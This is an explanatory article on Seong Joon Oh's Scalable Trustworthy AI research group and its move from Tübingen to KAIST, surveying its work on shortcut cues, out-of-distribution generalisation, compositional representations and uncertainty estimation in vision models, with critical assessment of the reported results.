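# Seong Joon Oh's Scalable Trustworthy AI group, from Tübingen to KAIST

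## The group, its institutions and what it means by "scalable"

Scalable Trustworthy AI (STAI) is a machine-learning research group at KAIST, a science and technology university in South Korea. Seong Joon Oh founded it in 2022 at the University of Tübingen in Germany and moved it to KAIST in 2026. It has about a dozen members, most of them doctoral and master's students. They study why models rely on the wrong evidence in their inputs and how to get usable uncertainty estimates from them. "Scalable" refers to their aim of finding remedies that still work on large models and datasets.

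### From Tübingen to KAIST

Oh studied mathematics at Cambridge and completed a doctorate at the Max Planck Institute for Informatics in 2018, with a thesis on the privacy and security implications of computer vision and machine learning. Oh then spent three and a half years as a research scientist at NAVER AI Lab, part of the South Korean internet company NAVER, before moving to Tübingen in 2022 as an independent group leader. Oh's current biography lists the Tübingen post as a W2 professorship, the middle of Germany's three professorial grades, lasting four years. By August 2025, when Oh gave the talk *Deploying General AI in the Private World*, Oh was also advising Parameter Lab, a company that works on language models.

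The group's German home was the Tübingen AI Center, a research institute that the university runs with the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. It is one of five such centers that the federal research ministry supports. Since 1 July 2022 it has received about 20 million euros a year, half from the federal government and half from the state of Baden-Württemberg. According to Gesundheitsindustrie BW's *National Research Center for cutting-edge AI research in Tübingen celebrates inception* (2023), the money runs until at least 2028, and the center's director, Matthias Bethge, expected it to double the founding team of professors and group leaders. The center now has 25 research groups and more than 300 scientists. STAI, which started in the same year as the permanent funding, was one of the small groups, with its own agenda and students.

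Oh's remaining link to Tübingen is not entirely clear. The University of Tübingen directory still placed Oh in the informatics department in July 2026, and the center still listed Oh as a professor that November. These listings may be out of date, since Oh's own biography describes the professorship as a past position. The students are better evidence of a tie. Elisa Nguyen and Arnas Uselis, who joined as doctoral students in Tübingen, are still members, and the group's website carries the logos of both universities. New doctoral students apply through KAIST. Oh's job is probably now in Korea, with some of the students finishing German degrees.

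### Why labels do not settle the cue

People nearly always photograph trains on rails, so a classifier trained to recognise trains in photographs can score very well by looking for rails. It may well then report a train when shown an empty track. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023), the textbook that grew out of Oh's Tübingen course and has Oh as its last author, uses this example, which introduces most of the vocabulary the group needs. The shape of the locomotive and the rails beneath it are both *cues*, features of the input on which a model can base its prediction. The rails are a *shortcut cue*, because they predict the label in the training photographs without being essential to the task.

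*Out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation* means performing well on data that differ systematically from the training data, and a model that relies on rails is poorly suited to it. The differences come in several kinds. In what the textbook calls cross-domain generalisation, the new data contain something absent from the training data, as when an office's face recognition system sees a colleague in a party costume. In cross-bias generalisation, only the combination is new, as when one colleague wears another's jacket. The second case is cleaner for studying shortcuts because the training data included both the face and the jacket, so the only question is which one the model uses to identify the person.

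Oh says machine learning researchers have focused too much on "what" and too little on "how". "What" is whether the model gets the answer right, and "how" is which cues and reasoning it uses to get there. In the textbook's notation, X is the input, Y the label and Z the cue. Ordinary supervised learning estimates the relation between X and Y from (X, Y) pairs. The "how" problem requires estimating the joint distribution P(X, Z, Y), which researchers have mostly tried to recover from the same pairs.

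A toy dataset illustrates the difficulty. It has three shapes in three colours, and in the training set every circle is red, every triangle green and every square blue. The textbook calls this a diagonal dataset because the examples fill only the diagonal of the three-by-three grid of shapes and colours. Classifying by colour and classifying by shape both give 100% training accuracy. But if the user wanted shape and the model then saw all nine combinations equally often, classifying by colour would be right for only three of them.

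A better learning algorithm cannot solve this problem if it sees only the training data, because those data are the same whether the user wants the model to classify by colour or by shape. In each of the six off-diagonal cells, the colour and shape answers differ, so a prediction can be right for at most one of the two tasks. A model's accuracies on the two tasks therefore add up to at most 12/9, and it scores two thirds or less on at least one of them. In practice, networks usually favour the simpler cue, which may not be the one the user wanted.

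Mucsányi and colleagues generalise the point by treating model development as a closed system. Its inputs are a dataset, annotations, the architecture's built-in preferences and the engineers' know-how, and no new information can arise inside it. They conclude that any paper reporting that it has solved cross-bias generalisation from a diagonal dataset alone has used a hidden source of information. Their worked example involves a related kind of leakage. *Self-Challenging Improves Cross-Domain Generalization* tested ways of suppressing features on PACS, a benchmark of photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches, where a model trains on three styles and is tested on the fourth. Average accuracy rose from 79.94% for the baseline to 82.91% for the best variant, but the paper selected that variant by its score on the held-out styles, so the selection used information from the test data.

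A year earlier, in an October 2022 talk announced in NAVER LABS Europe's *Scalable trustworthy AI* (2022), Oh had argued that benchmarks suit the "what" problem but not the "how" problem. Benchmarks make comparisons fair by fixing the ingredients researchers may use, but the "how" problem requires a new ingredient. Without one, researchers compete with increasingly complicated tricks that probably overfit the benchmark. Oh proposed looking for new types of data, even if this made comparisons less fair. The textbook describes where such data might come from. Annotators currently supply only the "what", by labelling, while engineers supply the "how" indirectly, by retraining and checking until the model behaves. The textbook favours getting some of the "how" from annotators too, for instance through photographs of rails with no train on them or records of annotators' mouse movements as they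 work.

The arithmetic above is correct, but it assumes a perfect correlation, which real datasets seldom have. The internet has photographs of trains in museums and on lorries, for example. The textbook accepts that even a small share of examples that break the correlation makes the problem solvable again, if they come with labels for the cue. It also notes that a face recognition system trained on billions of identities hardly needs to generalise to unseen people, because few are left. More data of the same kind can therefore sometimes replace a new kind of data, and which is cheaper in a given case is an empirical matter. The textbook says only that (X, Y) pairs will "likely" not suffice, whereas in the talk Oh called new ingredients the only way to make the problem solvable.

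### What "scalable" means

The group's website describes its distinguishing aim as widely applicable solutions that people can deploy at scale. The textbook's fifth chapter explains what makes this hard. Most research on trustworthy machine learning uses toy data, with up to about 1,000 dimensions per example, up to about 100,000 examples, and rich labels that record the background or colour as well as the class. Researchers can try an idea on such data in minutes and tune a method with many settings. The datasets that matter in practice have at least 10,000 dimensions per example, at least a million and sometimes a billion examples, and noisy or missing labels. One validation run can take days or weeks, and researchers lack the annotations to work out why a method failed.

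A method is scalable in the group's sense if it survives that step. The requirement favours methods with few settings, simply because nobody can afford to tune the others. Mucsányi and colleagues do not want to abolish toy data. They propose inventing freely on small datasets, finding out why an idea works, stripping away whatever turns out to be unnecessary, and carrying the remainder to large ones. (The word has a different sense in "scalable oversight", the alignment researchers' term for supervising AI systems whose work people can no longer easily check themselves.)

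Their main evidence comes from DomainBed, a suite of seven image datasets for testing generalisation to unseen domains. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* introduced the suite. The baseline is plain training, which pools all the training data, ignores which domain each image came from, and minimises the average error. With fair tuning, it reaches an average accuracy of 68.9% on the unseen domains. Eight specialised methods score between 68.2% and 69.4%.

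The results on individual datasets show the effect of scale more clearly than the averages do. Invariant risk minimisation is a method for finding features whose relation to the label stays the same across domains. On Colored MNIST, a set of small tinted digits, it scores 70.2% against 58.5% for plain training. On DomainNet, a far larger and more varied collection, it scores 36.0% against 41.6%, so testing on the digits alone would have led to the wrong conclusion. Two of the eight methods do beat plain training on DomainNet, but by less than one percentage point.

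For these figures, every method could choose its settings using images from the test domain, which is the leak the textbook warns against. Even with that help, the specialised methods gained almost nothing on average. The same thing happened in weakly supervised object localisation, where a model must find an object in an image after training only on labels that name it. Under equal tuning, a method from 2016 averaged 61.2%, and five later ones, each published as an improvement, scored between 59.2% and 60.9%.

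These results support the group's view that complicated algorithms have brought little improvement on fixed data. Plain training also does poorly, classifying well under half of the DomainNet images correctly. The group also holds that new data would help more, but these results do not show that. Supporting that claim requires experiments that add information and measure the gain.

Scalability also depends on price. Large datasets are the ones with few labels, so a remedy that needs careful annotation of every cue in every image would not be scalable in the group's sense. Oh's biographies therefore stress obtaining human guidance cost-effectively. The textbook estimates that crowdsourced annotation of a million images can cost up to a million dollars, and that a large dataset with new kinds of supervision might cost from 10,000 to 10 million euros to build. It argues that the expense is worthwhile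 because others can reuse the dataset and because richer data let the method stay simple. It compares this expense with the recurring cost of the alternative, in which a company employs engineers at 100,000 dollars or more a year to keep relabelling and retraining as real-world data diverge from the training set.

### Trust, productivity and the 2026 programme

Oh makes the same economic argument for the field in public. In *Deploying General AI in the Private World*, Oh argued that general-purpose AI, despite its achievements in mathematics and coding, was not yet ready to greatly increase human productivity. The obstacles Oh named were the difficulty of encoding nuanced human intent, managing feedback for alignment and debugging, and privacy, compliance and trust. By January 2026, Oh's home page carried the stronger claim that trustworthiness is "the last barrier to the AI productivity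 revolution". The description of Oh's first KAIST course, in Scalable Trustworthy AI's *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2026), uses the milder phrase "one of the remaining hurdles".

The milder wording has held up better. By late 2026 more than a billion people were using AI, and AI was writing most of the code at the leading laboratories, although all the problems on Oh's list remained. People will evidently use a system they only partly trust, at least where they can easily catch its mistakes. Oh's claim is more plausible for work where mistakes are hard to catch. In the textbook's example, ten AI doctors advise a patient to start chemotherapy, but the patient would still want to see the tumour on the scan.

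When the group moved to KAIST, it put a new programme, *knowledge-intelligence separation*, at the top of its website. The programme is about large language models, whereas most of the earlier work was on images. According to the group, these models hallucinate, fail to keep learning, leak private information, and cost too much to train and personalise. It also says their knowledge is hard to correct, which makes compliance with European data protection law impractical. The group proposes keeping facts in external modules that people can read and edit, and leaving reasoning and generalisation in the model.

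This would help, if it worked, because training spreads what a language model learns across billions of weights. Nobody can identify the weights that hold a particular person's address, so deleting the address means retraining the model or applying a patch that may disturb something else. If the address is in a database, deletion takes one operation. An answer that draws on the database can also include a pointer to the entry it used, which would give training data attribution (estimating how much each training example contributed to a prediction) by design. A hospital could plug in its own records without retraining anything.

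The group compares this with the separation of code from data in the 1960s, which it credits with making the modern software industry possible. The comparison illustrates the benefits well, since a single program can serve a thousand customers if each brings its own data. It is a much weaker reason to expect success, because programmers wrote the code themselves and could put the boundary where they liked, while training a neural network leaves facts wherever they happen to reduce the error.

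Judging by the titles, no paper on the group's publication list clearly tests the idea. The closest is probably *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Realistic Knowledge Conflicts*, which examines what models do when a document contradicts what they learned in training. Any external store will have this problem as long as the model's weights also hold facts. Other groups have run more direct tests.

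One approach, the limited memory language model, imposes the separation during pretraining by moving facts into an external database, so the weights never have to store them. In ordinary retrieval, by contrast, a finished model looks things up but keeps the facts already stored in its weights. According to *Co-LMLM* (2026), the original design trains faster and allows direct editing, but every fact must fit the form subject, relation, object, and lookups depend on brittle text queries. That form suits "Warsaw is the capital of Poland" but not the reasons a treaty failed. *Co-LMLM* keeps the editable database and relaxes both constraints.

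*Mixture-of-Memories* (2026) is less radical. It leaves an existing language model frozen and adds two kinds of trained memory, with a router that sets how much each source contributes to the next word. Changeable facts go into a separate store that bypasses the router, because the store may be empty while the router trains, and the router would then learn to ignore it. For each question, the system retrieves a fact and inserts the answer only if a gate accepts the match. New facts take effect without retraining, but the frozen model still contains whatever it originally learned, so the design does little for a person who wants private information removed.

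An obvious objection to the programme is that facts and reasoning may not be separable. Yang, Gao and Wu (*Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, 2026) compared models' fast answers with their slower, reasoned ones, and located knowledge mainly in the network's lower layers and reasoning mainly in the higher ones. This is some evidence that the two are at least roughly separable, but they may still overlap a good deal, and finding them in different layers doesn't show that one can be removed while the other stays intact. Designs that separate them during pretraining therefore look more promising.

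The group still has to decide what counts as a fact. To look up whether two drugs interact, a model must already know that drugs can interact, which seems to belong with the reasoning. An example from the group's earlier work is also hard to classify. The knowledge that a train remains a train without its rails could be a database entry or part of a model's general competence. If it is part of general competence, the choice of cue stays in the weights, the part of the system that the new programme leaves unchanged.

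## How models choose cues and how the group tries to correct them

### Which cue a network picks up

A diagonal dataset doesn't determine which cue a network should use, but a network trained on one will still learn to use some cue. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) tested which cues networks choose. They did this work at NAVER AI Lab, before the Tübingen group existed. They called the experiment WCST-ML, after the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which psychologists use to see whether a patient can switch from one sorting rule to another.

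The network trains on the diagonal and then classifies images from the whole grid. Suppose that in training every small red circle has label 1, every medium-sized green triangle label 2 and every large blue square label 3. Size, shape and colour each predict the label perfectly in these images, so its answers on them don't reveal which cue the network uses. If it then labels a small blue triangle 1, it is using size, if 2, shape, and if 3, colour.

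To turn such answers into a score, the researchers defined an *unbiased accuracy* for each cue. With K cues that take L values each, the grid has Lᴷ cells, and the accuracy for cue k is

accₖ(f) = (1/Lᴷ) Σ Pr[f(X) = iₖ]

Here f is the network, the sum runs over all the cells, X is an image from a given cell, and iₖ is the value of cue k in that cell. On the three-by-three grid of colours and shapes described earlier, a network that uses only colour scores 100% on colour and 3/9, or 33.3%, on shape.

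The experiment used two datasets. The researchers added colours to DSprites, a set of simple shapes on a black background. UTKFace has about 33,000 photographs of faces labelled by age, gender and ethnicity. They trained three quite different architectures ten times each from different random starting weights: a plain feed-forward network, a small convolutional network called ResNet20 and a vision transformer. On DSprites, all three relied mainly on colour, with an unbiased accuracy near 100%. On the faces, all three used ethnicity more than gender, and gender more than age.

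The face result is less clear-cut than the DSprites one. None of the labelled attributes accounts for the networks' perfect accuracy on the diagonal, so the networks were probably also using something unlabelled. Scimeca and colleagues link the preference for ethnicity to skin colour, which would fit the DSprites result, but UTKFace has no separate label for skin colour. On DSprites, the order of the cues below colour is less certain than colour's first place. With all four cues present, the feed-forward network and the transformer relied so heavily on colour that accuracy on the other cues stayed at chance. Only ResNet20 showed an order among those cues: size, then shape, then orientation. When the researchers made colour uninformative, size became the preferred cue.

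Their explanation is that simple cues occupy more of the parameter space (all possible settings of a network's weights), so training is more likely to end at a solution that uses one. To test this, they trained networks to use a particular cue by labelling the whole grid according to that cue. They then shifted the weights by a random amount and retrained. Networks that had used colour returned to it even after large shifts, while those that had used size, shape or orientation gradually switched to colour.

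They also estimated how complex each cue is by finding the smallest version of ResNet20 that could memorise its labels. Colour took about 1,200 parameters, size 4,600 and shape 17,600, and even a network with 273,000 could not memorise orientation. ResNet20 used the cues in the same order. The link between complexity and abundance comes from earlier theory, which says that the probability that random weights produce a function f is at most about 2^(−aK(f)+b). K(f) is the length of the shortest program that computes f, and a and b are constants.

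I would separate two claims here.

 

The retraining experiment is fairly direct evidence that solutions based on colour take up more of the parameter space, at least around the points where the researchers started. Simplicity predicts the choice of cue well on DSprites, but the experiments do not establish it as the cause. The evidence for it is a match between two rankings of four cues in one synthetic dataset, and size and shape swap places in the retraining results. Nobody tested whether making a cue more complex, with everything else held fixed, changes the network's choice. The theoretical formula gives only an upper bound, and it applies to random weights, not trained ones.

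### Adding information to the data

If networks pick up the simple cue by default, researchers have to supply the information that the labels leave out. In two papers, Oh and researchers at NAVER AI Lab and elsewhere add such information and measure the gain.

In *Weakly Supervised Semantic Segmentation using Out-of-Distribution Data*, Lee, Oh and colleagues (2022) trained a model to mark an object's pixels using only labels that name the object. The usual method trains a classifier and maps which parts of an image raise its score for a label such as "train". The maps for "train" tend to include the rails, so the researchers added photographs of rails without a train to the training data.

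People who build an image dataset collect far more photographs than they keep, and the rejects are a natural source of pictures of empty rails. A classifier scores the rejects, and those with at least a 50% probability of containing a train are kept. A person then removes the ones that do contain a train. The classifier learns to label the remaining images "no train", while an extra loss term pushes its internal features for them away from its features for real trains. The researchers could not reconstruct the rejects for their benchmark, Pascal VOC, so they used images from another dataset.

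Adding one such image for each of the 20 classes raised the overlap between the maps and the true objects from 49.8% to 51.8%, though results varied widely between runs. Adding 100 to just 2,000 ordinary training images matched the result from the original 10,582 alone. The full set of 5,190 improved the final segmentations by 2.3 points. Trains, aeroplanes and boats were among the classes that improved most, as expected if the background was the problem. Results for dining tables got worse, possibly because the benchmark's masks count plates and food as part of the table.

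When Lee and colleagues added all the new images with the label "none of these classes", the overlap rose only from 49.5% to 50.0%. With the extra loss term, it reached 53.3%. That term cannot be used without the new images, so the result still supports adding new data, but it is weaker support for the group's view that richer data let the method stay simple.

Someone also has to check the images. In *Neglected Free Lunch*, Han, Choe and colleagues (2023) looked instead for information that annotators already produce. ImageNet is a standard collection with about 1.28 million photographs in its training set. Its annotators see a grid of photographs and click on the ones that show, say, a French bulldog. The dataset keeps their choices but discards where they clicked, which is usually on the dog.

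Nobody had saved the original clicks, so the researchers paid crowdworkers $24,000 to label the ImageNet training images again, and another $10,000 for COCO, a smaller dataset of everyday scenes. Of the ImageNet clicks they could check against a box around the object, 82.9% fell inside the box. The network learns to predict both the label and the click position. The researchers remove the click output after training, so the finished model needs no more computation to run.

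The largest vision transformer tested improved from 81.6% to 82.5% accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs, and from 26.1% to 31.1% on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because classifiers get them wrong. ResNet50, a widely used convolutional network, gained only 0.1 points on the ordinary photographs and lost 0.4 on ImageNet-A, but its drop in accuracy when objects appeared on unrelated backgrounds shrank from 6.3 to 5.6 points.

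More than half of that last improvement came from having a second task at all, since the loss still shrank to 5.9 points when Han and colleagues replaced the clicks with random points in a control experiment. The clicks clearly did better on a test that moves the object around the frame, where they added 1.6 points and random points subtracted 0.4. Collecting the clicks takes no extra work only for people who log them while building a dataset. The experiment may understate what those people would gain, because it used one annotator per image and the original ImageNet procedure used ten.

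### Getting more from existing data and networks

Most people work with datasets that someone else has already labelled. The Tübingen group has tried several remedies for such cases. One is to train several models that disagree, in the hope that some pick up cues the others miss. An earlier method, Agree to Disagree, trains models to agree on the labelled data and disagree on separate unlabelled images. It needs those extra images, and it compares every pair of models, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of models.

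Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues removed both obstacles in *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024). Their method weights each training image by the models' current error on it, which pushes the models to disagree mainly on hard images. It compares one random pair of models at a time and trains only the last two layers of each. The average of five such models scored 43.0% on ImageNet-A, against 37.9% for a single model and 39.9% for five that differed only in their random seeds. Fifty of them reached 50.6%, against 42.5% for fifty models with varied training settings.

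Probably none of these models had found the right cue. When Rubinstein and colleagues used the test answers to pick the best member of each ensemble for each test set, the best member of their ensemble was only about as good as the best member of an ordinary one. The gain therefore seems to come from combining models that make different mistakes. Too much disagreement can also make an ensemble inaccurate. The researchers used disagreement as a measure of epistemic uncertainty to detect images unlike the training data, and the ensemble that best detected corrupted images classified only 1.0% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly.

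A single trained network may also contain more useful information than its final answer reflects. The network processes an image in successive layers, and its final classifier receives only the last layer's output. In *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD Generalization*, Uselis and Oh (2025) froze trained networks, fitted a linear classifier to each earlier layer's output using the original training data, and kept the layer whose classifier did best on validation images from the new conditions.

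On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, accuracy for the group with the lowest accuracy rose from 56.0% with the last layer to 82.0% with the best earlier layer. On Waterbirds, which tests whether a model relies on backgrounds to classify birds, it rose from 79.4% to 87.1%. Test images from rare groups lie closer to training images of the same group in earlier layers than in the last layer, which may be why the earlier layers work better.

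On larger and more varied data, the gains are only 0.91 points on ImageNet-A and 0.34 on ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects. This is a poor result by the group's own standard of scalability. Uselis and Oh call the setting zero-shot because the classifiers train on no images from the new conditions, but choosing the layer still requires labelled images from those conditions. These labels are the kind of outside information that the textbook says every solution needs.

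A blunter remedy is to remove the background before the image reaches the classifier. Researchers in object-centric learning try to build networks that represent each object separately, and most have concentrated on getting the network to discover the objects by itself. Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* that ordinary segmentation models are now better at discovering objects. On synthetic scenes with 11 to 23 objects, the masks from one such model scored 63.8% for overlap with the actual objects, against 29.9% for the best specialised method.

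Their own method, OCCAM, divides an image into masks, blanks out everything outside each mask in turn, and classifies what is left. It then keeps the answer for the mask it identifies as holding the main object. On a subset of ImageNet-D with misleading backgrounds, OCCAM reached 78.5% accuracy, compared with 71.5% with masks from an object-centric model and 73.3% for LLaVA 1.5, a general vision-language model. On UrbanCars, another test of misleading backgrounds, some versions reached 100%.

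The difficulty is picking the mask. One of OCCAM's selection rules uses the uncertainty of an ensemble of classifiers. Another picks the mask that gives the correct label the highest probability, which requires knowing the correct label. Rubinstein and colleagues include that rule only to measure how good the masks are. The measure is generous because an image with ten masks gives the classifier ten chances to be right. They say that their high scores depend on finding the right object and that this remains a challenge.

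*Mask-supervised Object-centric Representation Learning with LeJEPA* (2026) offers a possible way around this. It also separates finding objects from representing them, on the grounds that no network has yet learned to do both together on natural images. But it uses masks only during training, so the finished model has no masks to choose between.

### The risk of choosing models by ordinary accuracy

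All of these methods require choosing between layers, settings or whole models. A common recommendation is to choose by accuracy on held-out data of the same kind as the training data. This has some support, since in several comparisons in vision and language, models that were more accurate on such data also tended to do better out of distribution.

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found real datasets on which models that do better on data like their training data tend to do worse on data that differs from it. For example, if 95% of train photographs include rails, a model that relies on the rails may do slightly better on similar photographs and much worse on trains in museums. Anyone who selects models by their accuracy on similar photographs will then discard the ones that would have done best in the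 museum, and a study that selects models this way cannot detect the inverse correlation.

Teney and colleagues claim only that exceptions to the general tendency occur in practice, but these exceptions make ordinary accuracy unsafe as the sole criterion for choosing a model. Choosing a model by its accuracy on the test images would be the leak described earlier. The remaining option is to collect a separate set of labelled images from the new conditions and use those to choose.

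### New combinations of familiar concepts

The off-diagonal cells in WCST-ML contain familiar colours and shapes in unfamiliar combinations. Recognising both the colour and the shape in such a cell is an example of *compositional generalisation*. Similarly, a model that has seen many photographs of a cat on a person but none of a person on a cat should recognise the person in either.

The group's *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) belongs to a line of work on sufficient conditions for compositional generalisation. In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026), Uselis, Dittadi and Oh studied necessary conditions, asking what a model's internal representations must look like if it generalises to every new combination.

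Their theorem concerns n concepts with two values each, such as red or green and circle or triangle. An encoder turns each image into a vector, and a linear classifier reads the concepts off that vector. The classifier is trained by gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss, the standard measure of error for classifiers. The theorem applies when the training set contains either any 2ⁿ⁻¹ + 1 combinations of values, just over half of the total, or one combination plus the n others that differ from it in exactly one concept. With ten concepts, that means 513 or 11 of the 1,024 possible combinations.

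The theorem also assumes a demanding form of generalisation. The vector space must have room for every combination. A classifier trained on any permitted set must classify every combination correctly, and its probabilities must be the same whichever permitted set it was trained on.

Under these assumptions, each image's vector must be a sum of components, one per concept. The vector for a green triangle, for instance, must equal the vector for a green circle plus that for a red triangle minus that for a red circle. The change from red to green must also be at right angles to the change from circle to triangle. The theorem doesn't cover the diagonal dataset, because with two concepts that dataset contains only red circles and green triangles, and a permitted training set has three combinations.

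The requirement of identical probabilities is very strict, and Uselis and colleagues describe it as an idealisation that real models may meet only approximately. Their framework also leaves out relations between objects, so it covers recognising the person and the cat but not which is on top. The theorem gives designers a target but not a method for training a model to reach it.

The researchers then looked for this structure in existing models, including CLIP and SigLIP, which learn from images with captions, and DINO, which learns from images alone. They found that the models' vectors partly decompose into a sum over concepts, and that the directions for different concepts are nearly at right angles. Models with more of this structure were also more accurate on unseen combinations, as expected from the theorem, although better training could also explain the correlation by improving both.

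## How the group estimates and tests uncertainty

### What an uncertainty score can mean

A classifier that relies on the wrong cue does less harm if its users can tell when to distrust it. The group did its main work on uncertainty in 2023 and 2024, much of it with Michael Kirchhof, then a doctoral student in Tübingen.

A photograph may be so dark that nobody could tell whether it shows a train or a tram. This uncertainty is *aleatoric*, meaning it comes from ambiguity in the input. A better camera could reduce it, but more training data would not. A sharp photograph of a monorail causes *epistemic* uncertainty in a classifier that has never seen one. This uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge, and more training images could reduce it.

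*Calibration* is agreement between stated confidence and how often the model is right. Suppose a classifier labels 100 photographs, gets 90 right and gives a confidence of 60% every time. It is accurate but badly calibrated, since answers with 60% confidence should be right about 60 times in 100. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts the N answers into bins by confidence and averages the gaps:

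ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ|/N) · |accuracy(Bₘ) − confidence(Bₘ)|

Here all the answers fall into one bin, so the error is |0.90 − 0.60| = 0.30. Replacing every 60% with 90% would reduce the error to zero, but the scores still wouldn't help find the ten mistakes. The AUROC measures how well scores identify mistakes. It is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

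### Images as distributions on a sphere

In 2019, before founding the group, Oh co-developed *hedged instance embeddings*, in which a network represents an image as a distribution instead of a point, with a wider distribution for a more ambiguous image. In *Uncertainties of Latent Representations in Computer Vision*, Kirchhof (2024) recalls someone at a conference asking how anyone knew that such widths were correct. Oh had been looking for a mathematical answer to the same question.

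Kirchhof, Kasneci and Oh (2023), in *Probabilistic Contrastive Learning Recovers the Correct Aleatoric Uncertainty of Ambiguous Inputs*, found one for contrastive learning, which trains an encoder to place images as points on a sphere, with similar images close together and dissimilar ones far apart. The theory assumes that each image comes from a hidden point on another sphere, and that this point encodes what the image shows. Earlier researchers had proved that contrastive training recovers these hidden points, up to a rotation of the whole sphere, if each image could have come from only one of them. The dark photograph does not meet that condition, because several neighbouring points could have produced it.

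The new encoder therefore outputs a direction μ(x) and a concentration κ(x) for each image x. The direction is the most likely hidden point, and the concentration is high when few other points are plausible. Together they define a von Mises–Fisher distribution, roughly a bell curve on a sphere, with density

P(z|x) = C(κ(x)) · exp(κ(x) μ(x)·z)

where z is a point on the sphere and C makes the total probability one. During training, the researchers draw 512 random points from each image's distribution, compute the ordinary contrastive score for each draw, and average. Nobody labels any image as ambiguous. The encoder can still learn which ones are, because an ambiguous image appears in similar pairs with a wider variety of partners.

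The proof has four steps:

1. With unlimited dissimilar images to compare against, the loss is lowest exactly when the encoder's distributions imply the correct chance, for every two images, that they form a similar pair.
2. That chance depends only on the angle between the two directions and on the two concentrations.
3. The chances can match for all pairs only if all the angles and concentrations match.
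4. Two sets of directions with identical angles between them differ only by a rotation.

The ideal encoder therefore outputs Rμ(x) and κ(x), where R is one fixed rotation. The rotation is harmless because it leaves all distances between images unchanged.

The assumptions are strong. The hidden points must cover the sphere evenly, the researchers must know how close the hidden points of similar images lie, and training must reach the best possible solution. Each image's true distribution must also be von Mises–Fisher, which has a single peak, so the assumptions exclude an image of a shape in fog that could be a train or a barn but nothing in between.

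To check the theorem, Kirchhof and colleagues simulated data with known true distributions. For ambiguous inputs, the rank correlation between true and estimated values was 0.99 for the directions (measured through the angles between them) and 0.82 for the concentrations. For clearer inputs, whose true concentrations lay between 64 and 128, the correlation for concentrations fell to 0.64 and the encoder was badly overconfident, with a typical error of 125. The researchers attribute this to the finite number of random draws, which biases the estimate of the loss.

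They then trained on CIFAR-10H, a set of small photographs with about fifty human labels each. The estimated uncertainty had a rank correlation of 0.68 with how much of an image they had cropped away, but only 0.29 with how much the annotators disagreed. The simulation results also poorly predicted which method would work on photographs. A rival loss called ELK ranked the simulated concentrations best, at 0.92, but did worst on annotator disagreement, at 0.14. Hedged instance embeddings had almost no correlation in the simulation, at −0.02, but reached 0.28 on the photographs. The theorem shows that the new loss has the right optimum, but it seems to have little bearing on how close a real network gets to it.

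### Carrying uncertainty over to new datasets

People routinely apply pretrained vision models to their own images, but they usually have to train an uncertainty estimate from scratch. In *URL*, Kirchhof, Mucsányi and colleagues (2023) tested whether uncertainty estimates transfer too. They trained eleven estimators on ImageNet and applied them, without further training, to photographs of birds, cars and products sold online.

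The model has no outputs for the new classes, so the benchmark tests its representation instead. It finds each image's nearest neighbour in that representation and counts the image as correctly placed if the two belong to the same class. The score, R-AUROC, is the probability that a wrongly placed image has higher uncertainty than a correctly placed one. The two best methods were the contrastive one above, at 0.569, and *loss prediction*, at 0.568. A network trained directly on the new classes reached 0.68.

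Good uncertainty estimates on ImageNet did not predict good ones elsewhere (the rank correlation was 0.09). Checking whether a model gives cropped images higher uncertainty than the originals was a better guide, with a correlation of 0.54, and it requires no labels.

Loss prediction is much simpler than the other leading method. A small extra network learns to predict how large the classifier's error will be on each image. *Pretrained Visual Uncertainties* (Kirchhof, Collier and colleagues, 2024) builds on this method because it scaled better in the first experiments. In the original version, training the extra network damaged the classifier, so the researchers blocked its training signal from reaching the shared layers. This also let them compute each image's features once and store them, which made training up to 180 times faster. Training time for a large vision transformer fell from 18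 days to under two and a half hours on one graphics processor. They also trained the extra network to rank images by error instead of predicting the size of the error, so its scores are not calibrated probabilities.

The average R-AUROC on birds, cars and products rose to 0.608. Across twelve unseen datasets, the score ranged from 0.758 on Caltech101, a collection of everyday objects, to 0.495 on photographs of house numbers, which is no better than guessing. In a search for matching pet photographs, 22.8% of results were wrong. Refusing the most uncertain 10% of queries reduced the error rate to 19.6%, and also removing the most uncertain 10% of the database reduced it to 16.3%.

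Kirchhof and colleagues conclude that the scores capture aleatoric uncertainty and almost no epistemic uncertainty. The scores rise when someone blurs an image or covers part of it, and they are no higher on unseen datasets than on the training data. That suits a ready-made module, since otherwise every image in a new dataset would look uncertain. But users can't tell from the scores that they have moved to a kind of image on which the scores fail, such as house numbers. The spread of the original classifier's probabilities did about as well, doing better on five of the twelve datasets. The new module's main advantage is that it is small and doesn't require keeping a classifier with 21,000 outputs.

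### Do aleatoric and epistemic scores differ?

Many methods produce several predictions for one image, for instance from an ensemble, and then split the total uncertainty with a formula:

entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of the predictions + disagreement between them

Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are. If two models both give a train and a tram 50% each, the total is one bit, and all of it counts as aleatoric. The total is also one bit if one model is certain of a train and the other of a tram, but all of it then counts as epistemic.

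Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, tested whether the two parts measure different things in practice. They compared 19 methods on 13 tasks, using ImageNet and the smaller CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, the aleatoric and epistemic scores were nearly redundant, with a rank correlation between 0.78 and 0.99 for all twelve methods to which the formula applies. Some correlation is unavoidable because ambiguous images are also rare in ImageNet, but the researchers estimate that this explains a correlation of at most 0.45.

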